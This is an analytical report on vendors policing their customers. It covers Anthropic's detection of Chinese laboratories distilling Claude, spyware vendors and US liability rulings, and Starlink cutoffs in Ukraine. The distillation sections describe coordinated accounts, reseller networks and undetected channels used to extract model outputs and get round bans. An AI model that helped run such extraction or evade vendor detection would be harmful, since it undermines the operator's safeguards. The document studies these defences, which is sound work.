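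Anthropic compared IP addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata to link accounts to laboratories. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's published product plans. Other AI companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

The individual prompts were hard to distinguish from ordinary business requests. One typical example was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The networks also spread their requests across cloud platforms, where Anthropic often doesn't hold the logs.

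On September 8, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), backed the accusations in a joint advisory. They accused six firms of copying American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some of the detail is doubtful. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of V3, but they don't specify.

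The Reuters article in the Jerusalem Post included no reply from any of the accused firms. The public evidence comes from their competitors and from a government that regards China as a rival. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for tighter chip export controls, which would hurt the same firms. The basic accusation still seems credible because OpenAI described similar conduct by DeepSeek, as Just Security pointed out. The exact totals depend on whether Anthropic assigned each account to the right laboratory.

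### How long the campaigns lasted

Anthropic has published few dates for when each campaign began and when it noticed, but its figures put some limits on the delay. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. Even at that rate from the first day, Alibaba would have needed at least 50 days to reach 151 million exchanges, so Anthropic's bans failed to stop its largest known copier for at least seven weeks.

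Anthropic had noticed Alibaba's campaign well before it ended. The campaign ran from May into July, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported the first public accusation on June 26. At 3 million exchanges a day, the accounts could have sent no more than 108 million between then and the end of July, so at least 43 million of the 151 million must have come earlier. Anthropic was reporting 28 million at the time, which leaves a gap of at least 15 million. That gap may be only the last five days of traffic before the announcement, but it could be far larger if most of the campaign had already happened and Anthropic had not yet connected it to Alibaba.

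Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At that rate, closing as many accounts as were behind Alibaba's busiest days would take less than an hour and a half. The difficulty was finding the right accounts. At the peak, each account sent at most about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds, and a programmer's automated coding tool can easily send that many. In the February campaigns, accounts averaged only about 690 exchanges each in total.

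Closing accounts also does little if the customer can open new ones as quickly. Anthropic found a reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with the copying mixed in among unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic responded with stricter checks on the account types that resellers most often abused, such as those for students, security researchers and start-ups. This should make replacement accounts slower and more expensive to open.

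MiniMax's campaign is the only one that Anthropic says it caught before the copied model came out. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic writes of gaining "unprecedented visibility", so part of its delay in stopping the campaign may have been a deliberate choice to learn from it.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' live conversations, including sensitive ones, to Claude and trained on the replies. Those customers did not know that Anthropic was also receiving what they wrote. Such traffic is harder to recognise than bulk prompts because real people wrote the questions.

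### What the vendor still can't see

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. The methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working that is especially useful for training another model. Copiers now got 10 to 100 times fewer tokens (word fragments) of this reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to the copying, according to 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026).

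This is probably more effective than bans, because a laboratory that opens a new account runs into the same restriction. But it also catches some legitimate requests. Anthropic puts the share flagged by mistake below 0.1%, though Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* notes that a customer may have to pay for a wrongly blocked request. And a 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave about 15 million exchanges' worth of data, nearly as much as the three laboratories in the February disclosure took in total.

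The percentages also cover only the copying that Anthropic can recognise. Suppose laboratories used to take 100 units of data a month, all through channels Anthropic knew about, and now take 5 through those channels and 45 through others it hasn't found. Anthropic would measure a fall of 95%, but the true fall would be 50%. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they take through undetected channels.

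Vendors could roughly estimate how many reseller networks they miss by comparing the lists of those they have found. In an invented example, Anthropic finds 100 networks, OpenAI finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. OpenAI has therefore found 40% of Anthropic's networks. If it has also found 40% of all networks, there are about 200 in total. The two companies have found 140 between them, so they have missed about 60. This method assumes that each company's searches are independent. A network that hides well from one vendor probably hides well from the other, so the real number missed would be higher.

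### Making the product worse in secret

Anthropic has also tried limits that the customer would not notice. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would make the model less effective at some work on building competing models, without telling the user when this happened. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Begeek later reported that Anthropic had backed down over a hidden limit that upset researchers.

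Secretly degrading answers makes sense against a laboratory that is copying a model. A laboratory that sees a refusal knows it needs a new account, while one that gets subtly worse answers may train on them. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying also gets worse answers, and can't appeal because they don't know why.

Covertly altering a model's responses is also very close to what the Department of War said it feared from Anthropic, that the company would quietly change its model to suit its own judgement. Yet the department's National Security Agency joined the September advisory that urged AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. Deceiving a fraudster is different from deceiving an army that has paid for the product, but the technique is much the same. A vendor that has shown it can do this to one customer will find it harder to assure another that it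 never would.

### What a banned customer loses

A company that loses Claude can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. By late 2026 the best of these were Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. That lag matters little for summarising documents, answering customers or writing ordinary code. RTÉ reported that US companies' refusal to serve China had encouraged the growth of local alternatives, including Alibaba's.

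Copied AI models may trail the originals by more than test scores suggest. In an April 2026 memo, White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that copied models can appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A firm that needs the most difficult work done may therefore lose more than it expects if it is cut off.

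A rival laboratory loses the most from an effective ban, because it wants the newest model's answers as training data and an older open model can't supply them. MiniMax's rapid switch suggests how much it valued those answers. Stricter logging hasn't kept such laboratories away from the strongest models either. The US agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi-K3, despite the 30-day retention rule. Anthropic acknowledged one copying case that involved Fable or the related Mythos models in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

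It is unclear how much the copying helped, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the main open question. The agencies call the copying the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. The benefit surely varies between firms. In February, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about as many as Alibaba's accounts sent in 75 minutes at their peak, so Claude may have contributed little to DeepSeek's success.

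To the extent that copying works, it also weakens the limits vendors place on everyone else. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. An army or intelligence service that Anthropic cut off could download a model trained partly on Claude's answers and run it on its own machines, where no vendor would monitor it.

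## Spyware vendors and liability for what customers do

Spyware companies sell mainly to police forces and intelligence services, and for more than a decade they have promised to cut off customers who abuse their products. The software secretly takes over a phone and copies messages after the phone has decrypted them. Hacking Team, NSO Group and Paragon all had rules against abuse and some way to stop serving a customer, but outsiders discovered most of the publicly known abuse. A US court held NSO liable in 2024 for its own part in the hacking, not for failing to control its customers.

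### Hacking Team's and NSO's promises

Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, said in its customer policy that it would stop supporting its software for governments that used it for gross human rights abuses, and that the software would soon become useless without support. The threat was credible because spyware needs constant updates, as phone makers fix the flaws it exploits and antivirus companies learn to recognise it. In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's internal files, which let outsiders compare the policy with what its managers had done.

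The spyware vendor Hacking Team was slow to act against customers in Ethiopia and Sudan. In February 2014, Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines hacked phones, reported that someone had used Hacking Team's software against Ethiopian journalists working abroad. It reported more attacks on the journalists' broadcaster in March 2015. Leaked emails showed that Hacking Team asked its Ethiopian customer for an explanation after the first report but suspended support only after the second, and soon began negotiating a new contract. Sudan's intelligence service bought the software in 2012 and kept it until late 2014, after UN sanctions investigators had started asking questions. Hacking Team could have cut off both customers much earlier, but it would have lost the income.

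NSO, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, said in its first transparency report in June 2021 that it had cut off five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse. Court filings made public in 2024 put the number at ten. Because NSO didn't name them, outsiders couldn't check how long each had kept access after the first complaint. NSO also said that it did not operate Pegasus and could not see whom its customers targeted. It could examine a customer's logs after an allegation, but only with the customer's cooperation.

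The United Arab Emirates kept access to Pegasus for years after its government was suspected of misusing it. In August 2016 Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to install Pegasus on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, and said it suspected the government. Four years later an agency of the same state still had the spyware. An English court found that agents of Dubai's ruler had used it to hack his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers. This time NSO had an adviser warn the princess's solicitor, and it later ended the contract. It also stopped customers from targeting British phone numbers.

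A block on a country's phone numbers is easy to enforce because the software only has to check the prefix. NSO doesn't need to know whether the target is a journalist or a drug smuggler. But the block also protects the smuggler, and it doesn't protect a journalist whose number is from an unblocked country.

### Paragon's break with Italy

Paragon's contracts to supply its Graphite spyware to Italy's two intelligence agencies show how far a vendor can go in setting contractual limits and keeping records without seeing what the customer does. *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware « Graphite » da parte dei servizi di informazione* (COPASIR, 2025), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees the agencies, describes the arrangement. The foreign intelligence agency signed its contract in December 2023 and began using Graphite the next month. The contract prohibited use against journalists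 and human rights activists, and the licence did not cover a phone's microphone, camera or photo gallery.

Each operator had to log in with a username and password. The system kept a database of the material taken from phones and an audit register of every operation and login, including Paragon's own maintenance visits. The agency could not delete the register. Both records were kept on the agency's premises, and Paragon told the committee that it could not see the collected data and did not know who the targets were.

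The audit register could help settle a dispute afterwards, but it couldn't alert Paragon to abuse, because only the customer could read it. Anthropic has since accepted a similar arrangement with its business customers, who keep their own logs and receive the alerts themselves.

WhatsApp discovered how Paragon's customers were using Graphite. An attacker would add the target to a WhatsApp group and send a PDF file. The phone automatically generated a preview, which installed the spyware without the target clicking on anything. WhatsApp's security team noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, identified the flaw on December 11 and fixed it on December 17. On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp sent warnings to about 90 users it believed had been targeted, including seven with Italian numbers.

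The recipients included Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, activists who work with migrants. COPASIR confirmed that the intelligence services had used Graphite on them but found no breach of the contract. It accepted the explanation that the services had targeted the two men over activities possibly linked to irregular immigration, and not as human rights activists. Under this reading, the ban prohibits very little, since an intelligence service can nearly always give another reason for its interest in an activist. Paragon couldn't have challenged the explanation in time, because it didn't know who the targets were.

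Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, also received a warning. Committee members visited both agencies under investigation, typed his number into the Graphite system there and found no trace of him. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) asked whether the committee was trusting a graphical interface. The committee also received conflicting information about deletion. One passage of its report says that the customer can delete collected data itself, and another says that it needs the vendor's help. If the customer can delete data itself, the empty search result is weak evidence that the agencies did not target Cancellato, although the audit register should still have shown the operation.

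Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* identified a second Fanpage journalist targeted with Paragon's spyware, and said this suggested an effort against the news organisation. Prosecutors later confirmed that a journalist and activists had been targeted, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy prosecutors confirm activists and journalist targeted with Paragon Solutions spyware*. The committee could still be right about the Italian agencies. Paragon blocked customers from targeting some countries' phone numbers, but not Italy's, so a foreign government could have hacked Cancellato.

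Paragon and Italy disagree about who ended the relationship. *Spyware company Paragon Solutions ends contract with Italy* (Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida, 2025) reported on February 6, 2025, that Paragon had ended it. Six days later, the Italian government told parliament that nobody had cancelled any contract. According to COPASIR, Paragon and the two agencies agreed on February 14 to stop using Graphite on new targets, and a decision to end the contract followed some time later.

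In June Paragon said it had offered the government and parliament a way to determine whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. It ended the contracts because the authorities declined, according to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*. Italian intelligence sources told Decode39, an Italian news site, that they had ruled out the inspection months earlier as "invasive, unverifiable in terms of scope, results and methodology". COPASIR responded to Paragon's account by declassifying the transcript of its hearing with the company.

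The Italian objection is reasonable, since Paragon's founders include a former commander of Israel's Unit 8200 and few intelligence services would let such a company search their records. But if Paragon's account is true, it acted without proof of abuse when it asked for an inspection and left because it was refused. Microsoft similarly asked Israel's defence ministry to justify its use of disabled services. A vendor that can't see what its customers do could reserve the right in every contract to inspect and to leave if refused, though it would lose some customers who had done nothing wrong.

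COPASIR says that on September 5, 2024, the government authorised the use of Graphite in the operation involving Casarini, but it also says that the operation ended in May. Counting from September, the agencies could use Graphite on new targets for about 23 weeks before the suspension. WhatsApp's December fix did more than the suspension because it closed the route through WhatsApp into phones for all of Paragon's customers.

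The committee responded by asking parliament and the government to consider new rules for messaging companies, under which an official body might check whether an interception was legal before the company could warn the target. Warnings can ruin lawful investigations of terrorists or smugglers. But a government that could delay them would gain some control over the main way people learn that it has spied on them.

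### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

WhatsApp can also sue spyware companies for intruding on its own systems. In October 2019, it and its parent company, now Meta, sued NSO for using WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, according to the digital rights group Access Now. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign governments and shared their immunity from lawsuits. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2021 because NSO was a private company, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

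NSO also maintained that its customers operated Pegasus, but evidence in the case showed that a customer entered a phone number and NSO's system did nearly everything else, including sending the infected messages through WhatsApp and retrieving the data. NSO's engineers had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's software and built their own version to send messages that the ordinary app could not.

In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO was responsible for how Pegasus reached the phones, regardless of who chose the targets or why, so not knowing the targets' identities was no defence. WhatsApp's complaint would have been much the same even if all 1,400 targets had been terrorists.

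According to PureSource News, a jury awarded WhatsApp more than $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025, and Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million in October. That lowered them from about 375 times the compensation to nine times. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution seldom permits a double-digit multiple. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) gives the final total as $4,447,190, which is less than $3,200 for each person targeted. The money goes to WhatsApp rather than to those people.

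NSO seems much more worried about the permanent injunction Hamilton issued on October 17, 2025, which bars it from targeting WhatsApp. It had told her that such an order could "put NSO's entire enterprise at risk" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*). NSO appealed and asked her to suspend the order during the appeal. She refused in December, finding no "strong showing of likelihood of success" in its arguments on liability (MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025)).

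WhatsApp (2026) announced on June 8 that it was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt for continuing to target its users. An injunction, like a usage policy, works only if someone notices the breach. WhatsApp is better placed to notice than most vendors because the attacks have to pass through its own service.

### When a supplier answers for a customer's wrong

Most technology vendors supply a service that a customer uses to do harm, rather than breaking into anything themselves. To hold the vendor responsible, a victim usually has to show that the vendor aided and abetted the customer, meaning that it knowingly helped the customer do wrong. Since 2023 the Supreme Court has decided three cases that make this difficult.

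The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub for ISIS. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money but did too little to stop it. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong, which in this case was the nightclub attack.

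The justices required a guiltier state of mind from a defendant that gave little help, and said guilt is easier to infer when the help is direct and extraordinary. The companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities, but they treated ISIS like billions of other users. The family could not identify any legal duty to cut off customers who use a communications service for illegal purposes. The court did not rule out such a duty in some situations.

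Cox, an internet provider, had far more specific knowledge than the supplier in the previous case. Sony and other music companies sued it over subscribers who pirated songs. According to Baker Botts, Cox received more than 163,000 notices over about two years identifying internet addresses linked to piracy, but cut off only 32 subscribers for it. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox on March 25, 2026 (SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026)). A provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. To prove intent, the copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it (Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026)). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote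 that the court's precedents did not support liability "merely for failing to terminate Internet service" (Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026)).

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the new test. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a basis for liability (Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*). She objected that the majority had removed providers' incentive to police their users (Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*). Her concern seems justified, because a provider that ignored nearly all its notices would now have much the same legal position as one that investigated them. The ruling interprets only copyright law, but other suppliers will surely cite it.

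In the third case, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, accused the American company Cisco of designing a surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to find, arrest and torture them. They say that Cisco promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and that its engineers in California continued to support and expand the system. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

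In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on June 23, 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear certain claims by foreigners. They also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture, doesn't cover those who aid the torturer. Justices Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result on the torture law but dissented on the Alien Tort Statute, and Justice Sotomayor dissented on both.

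The majority ruled for Cisco because Congress, not the courts, decides who may sue, especially where a case would require judges to rule on a foreign government's conduct. It did not hold that Cisco's alleged conduct was acceptable. If the allegations are true, Cisco tailored its service to the wrongdoing, which Cox did not do. But the court in *Cox* was applying copyright law, and the Falun Gong members had no comparable law to sue under.

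| Case | What the supplier knew | The supplier's own part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twitter v. Taamneh* | That ISIS used its platform | The same service everyone received | Not liable |
| *Cox v. Sony* | Over 163,000 piracy notices | Ordinary internet access | Not liable |
| *Cisco v. Doe* | Allegedly, the purpose of the surveillance | Allegedly, custom design and continuing support | No right to sue |
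| *WhatsApp v. NSO* | Not the targets' identities, it said | Built and ran the system that reached the phones | Liable |

The only supplier that lost was the one that claimed to know the least about what its customers were doing.

The anti-terrorism law used in the Twitter case would rarely help the victims of an army or a ministry either. Only Americans can bring aiding-and-abetting claims under it, and only over acts that a designated foreign terrorist organisation committed, planned or authorised. Victims might still bring other claims, for example under state law or in foreign courts, and Congress could create a new right to sue.

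### Whether monitoring increases the risk

A vendor's lawyer might advise against monitoring customers because aiding and abetting requires knowledge. If the vendor never looks at what a customer does, a victim will struggle to prove that the vendor knew about the abuse. If the vendor reads its alerts and keeps serving the customer, the victim can use those alerts as evidence against it.

The Twitter and Cox rulings weaken this advice for a vendor that sells a standard service to everyone. Cox won despite receiving an enormous number of warnings. An AI company that detects a few thousand suspicious accounts among millions, bans some and misses others, faces little risk of liability under these precedents.

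The advice is more persuasive when the vendor works closely with one customer. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court stressed that the platforms had a distant relationship with ISIS, screened almost nothing and gave it no special treatment. A vendor that trains a special model for an intelligence agency, negotiates its terms and sends engineers to work on site has a close relationship with the agency and gives it special treatment. The Court also said that a supplier might be liable if it provided routine services "in an unusual way", or sold goods so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group amounted to helping with a foreseeable attack. It cited a 1943 case about a company that mailed morphine to an illicit operation in amounts far above normal. Justice Jackson added that other allegations and a fuller record could lead to different conclusions.

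Suppose an agency uses a custom model to track dissidents, and the vendor's monitor flags it. If the vendor reads the alert and still improves the model for the agency, a victim with a right to sue would have strong evidence that the vendor knowingly and substantially helped the agency. If the vendor stops the work, the same alert shows that it acted responsibly. So in this kind of relationship, monitoring increases legal risk mainly for a vendor that wouldn't act on what it found.

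A vendor is rarely liable just for carelessly failing to monitor, because the victim must first show that the vendor had a duty to protect people from its customer. The Supreme Court found no such duty in the Twitter case. But American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if the person believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A vendor that turns off its alerts after a credible newspaper report of misuse could therefore face liability. One that never built a monitor, or promised all its customers privacy from the start, has a much better defence.

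In the United States, a vendor currently faces less legal risk if it doesn't monitor customers than if it monitors them and does nothing about what it finds. A vendor that intends to keep a valuable customer whatever happens therefore has a reason not to monitor. Microsoft refuses to open customers' files, and Anthropic sends alerts only to the customer. Both policies have respectable privacy reasons, but they also leave the vendor knowing less, and a vendor with worse motives could copy them.

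The NSO case suggests that a vendor takes on added legal risk when it runs the product itself. A hosted AI model runs on machines that the vendor or a cloud company controls. If an agency told a hosted AI agent to break into a foreign company's network, the attack might come from the vendor's own servers. The foreign company could argue that the vendor had done the hacking, as WhatsApp argued about NSO. The vendor would have a decent defense, because anti-hacking law requires intent and a general model has many legitimate uses, whereas NSO designed Pegasus to break into phones. The defense would be weaker if the vendor had trained the model for offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's national security policy allowed.

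The vendor doesn't run the model in an isolated deployment, so a victim would have to argue that it aided and abetted the customer. Anthropic's lack of access to Claude Gov helped it answer the accusation of sabotage, and would probably help it against this claim too. A contractor working for the US government may have further protection, since courts often shield contractors that do what the government lawfully told them to do. A vendor that hosts a model for a foreign agency can't count on that protection, since US courts refused NSO a similar immunity.

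A vendor also risks a lawsuit for breach of contract if it wrongly cuts off a customer. But the people a foreign ministry spies on have no contract with the vendor, and since the Cisco ruling they have fewer ways to sue in an American court.

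## Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Ukraine's army has depended on it since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and Russian troops later obtained it through smugglers. Soldiers connect through terminals the size of a pizza box, and Ukraine had received more than 50,000 by April 2025. SpaceX runs the network, so it can cut off a terminal during a battle.

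### Blocking by place, terminal and speed

SpaceX can switch off service in a chosen area (geofencing). It can also block individual terminals, since each has its own identifiers and account, or disconnect any terminal that moves too fast.

| Type of block | What SpaceX checks | Who else can lose service |
|---|---|---|
| By place | Where the terminal is | Everyone in the area, on either side |
| By terminal | Whether it is on an approved list | Legitimate users missing from the list |
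| By speed | How fast it is moving | Cars, and drones that shoot down other drones |

SpaceX doesn't have to read anyone's messages to do any of this, so it avoids much of the trouble that AI vendors have with ambiguous prompts. In Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026), a network engineer says the company knows exactly where its terminals are. But a location doesn't show who is holding the terminal, and on a front line the two armies may be a few hundred metres apart. SpaceX couldn't just turn off service in all the occupied territories either. It kept service running in much of them partly at Ukraine's request, according to *'Catastrophe' for Russia as forces lose Starlink access across front line*.

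### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

The first account of Musk intervening in the war was partly wrong. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet in September 2022. The naval drones lost their signal and washed ashore. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to turn off, and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on (Snopes, 2023). Isaacson conceded that he had wrongly thought Musk made the policy on the night of the attack (Fortune, 2023). The Washington Post, which had published an extract, corrected it to say that Musk had already blocked coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast (The Daily Wire).

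Musk still made the decision in the corrected version. Isaacson also said that the Ukrainians had not known about the limit. Their not knowing may have done more harm than the refusal, because a navy that knows where its satellite link ends can choose another link or target. Ukraine kept attacking the Russian fleet, and in August 2023 a Russian warship suffered serious damage at the Novorossiysk naval base (SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023)).

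The second event of 2022 is more serious and less certain. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried in the Daily Asian Age, reported that Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson and in part of Donetsk around September 30, while Ukraine was retaking territory there. Three people familiar with the order said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian soldiers panicked, surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later took the town.

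SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted or what prompted it. The three sources believed Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian gains with nuclear weapons. The account is probably broadly right, since people inside SpaceX described the order and people at the front described its effects. But it rests on unnamed sources, so the Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) goes a little too far in stating it as fact.

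The troops couldn't tell at the time whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision to cut service. Starlink also fails by accident. In July 2025 a software problem took it down worldwide, and a Ukrainian commander reported that the entire front lost service for about two and a half hours (Roulette, Bryan-Low and Balmforth (2025), in *Musk cuts Starlink access during Ukraine counteroffensive*). When the network fails, only the vendor can tell a commander whether to wait ten minutes or call off the attack.

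### The 2023 limits on drones

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, acknowledged that the company had acted to stop Ukraine's army from controlling drones through Starlink, a use that was not "part of any agreement" (Roulette, 2023, *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*). She accepted military communications but not offensive use. She also admitted that SpaceX had given little thought to how customers might use the service, according to SpaceNews.

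Communication is hard to separate from use in attacks. Fortune (2023) reported that Ukrainian troops used the same links to locate the enemy and direct artillery, and that they had no viable alternative. A message giving a tank's location is communication, but a gunner can use it to aim. SpaceX never explained exactly what it had blocked, and the limits evidently didn't last or didn't work well. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that by late 2025 Ukrainian forces had been guiding drones through Starlink successfully for years.

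### Russian terminals and the approval list

SpaceX doesn't sell to Russia, but Russian troops bought terminals through intermediaries. In February 2024, Ukrainian military intelligence said the troops' use of the terminals was becoming "systemic" (Savage, in *Ukraine conflict*). By October, The Washington Post was linking black-market terminals to Russia's capture of the town of Vuhledar, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's illegal use of Starlink terminals hastened fall of Vuhledar, WP reports*.

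Russia then began mounting terminals on drones in large numbers. One special unit used these drones to hit moving vehicles on the Ukrainian army's main supply road in western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). On January 26, 2026, a drone guided through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours.

Ukraine asked SpaceX for help. The emergency measure was a speed limit on Starlink terminals, reportedly about 75 km/h, because strike drones usually fly faster than that (The Record). The limit also affected Ukraine's own drones. DroneXL (2026) reported that SpaceX could lift it for a terminal registered as a brigade's equipment.

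A full approval list followed in early February. Ukraine compiles the list, and SpaceX blocks every terminal in the country that isn't on it. Civilians register at post offices and government service centres, while the army has a separate secure channel. This division of work is sensible because Ukraine knows who its users are and SpaceX can disable their terminals. Khimich says the rules took effect on February 2, while the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dates the block to February 1, and OSW (2026), a Polish institute, dates it to February 5.

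The block hurt the Russian army badly. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) quotes an intercepted transmission in which a Russian soldier said his unit had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left. An adviser at Ukraine's defence ministry said that all Russian troop control had collapsed (UNN). Both accounts came through the Ukrainian side, which had an interest in making the damage look large, but territorial changes partly support them. Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres in five days, its fastest gains in two and a half years, according to an AFP analysis reported in Asia Business Daily's *Russian Forces Hit by Starlink Outage*. But OSW recorded Russian advances in Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk in the same period, so the adviser's claim of a total collapse is overstated.

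The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, expected the Russian army to fall back on laying cables. Russia is also building its own satellite network, Rassvet, which no foreign company could switch off (Katola, 2026, *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*).

Some Ukrainians lost service too, because soldiers often used privately bought terminals and some had not submitted them for verification in time. Ukraine updated the list of verified terminals only once a day (Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*), and a day's wait can be fatal to a unit under attack.

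The list also depends on accurate entries. SpaceX can enforce it perfectly and still serve the enemy if someone lies when registering a terminal at the post office. According to Khimich, Ukraine trusted the list until investigators found that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. No other source has confirmed the number, but the weakness is real, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms has the same one. Khimich concludes that a service anyone can buy can't reliably exclude hostile users, so a government has to restrict civilian purchases or accept some abuse.

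### The slowdown of October 2026

On the night of October 13–14, 2026, Ukrainian military terminals began losing their connection when they moved fast. The terminals had accounts for Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces, which runs over the Starlink satellites. Nobody had warned the Ukrainians. Drones lost their connections at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), and Meduza reported that several operations failed. The disruption affected attacks on Russian supply lines and also slowed the interceptor drones that protect Ukrainian cities. By October 15 the terminals worked at up to 160 km/h.

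Ordinary terminals in Ukraine had cut out at a little over 70 km/h since the emergency measures early in the year, but the army's special accounts were exempt. Several units now lost their connection at about 75 km/h, as if the exemption had stopped working. If so, a limit that Ukraine had requested against Russian drones was now affecting its own, because it depended on someone else to maintain the exemption. Someone could have removed the exemption deliberately, but a software fault could have had the same effect, which is one reason the dispute over responsibility has been so hard to settle.

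Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield in Ukraine came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026)). A senior official denied that President Trump had made any such request. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit was up to the military or the president. Five days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reported that Musk had made the decision.

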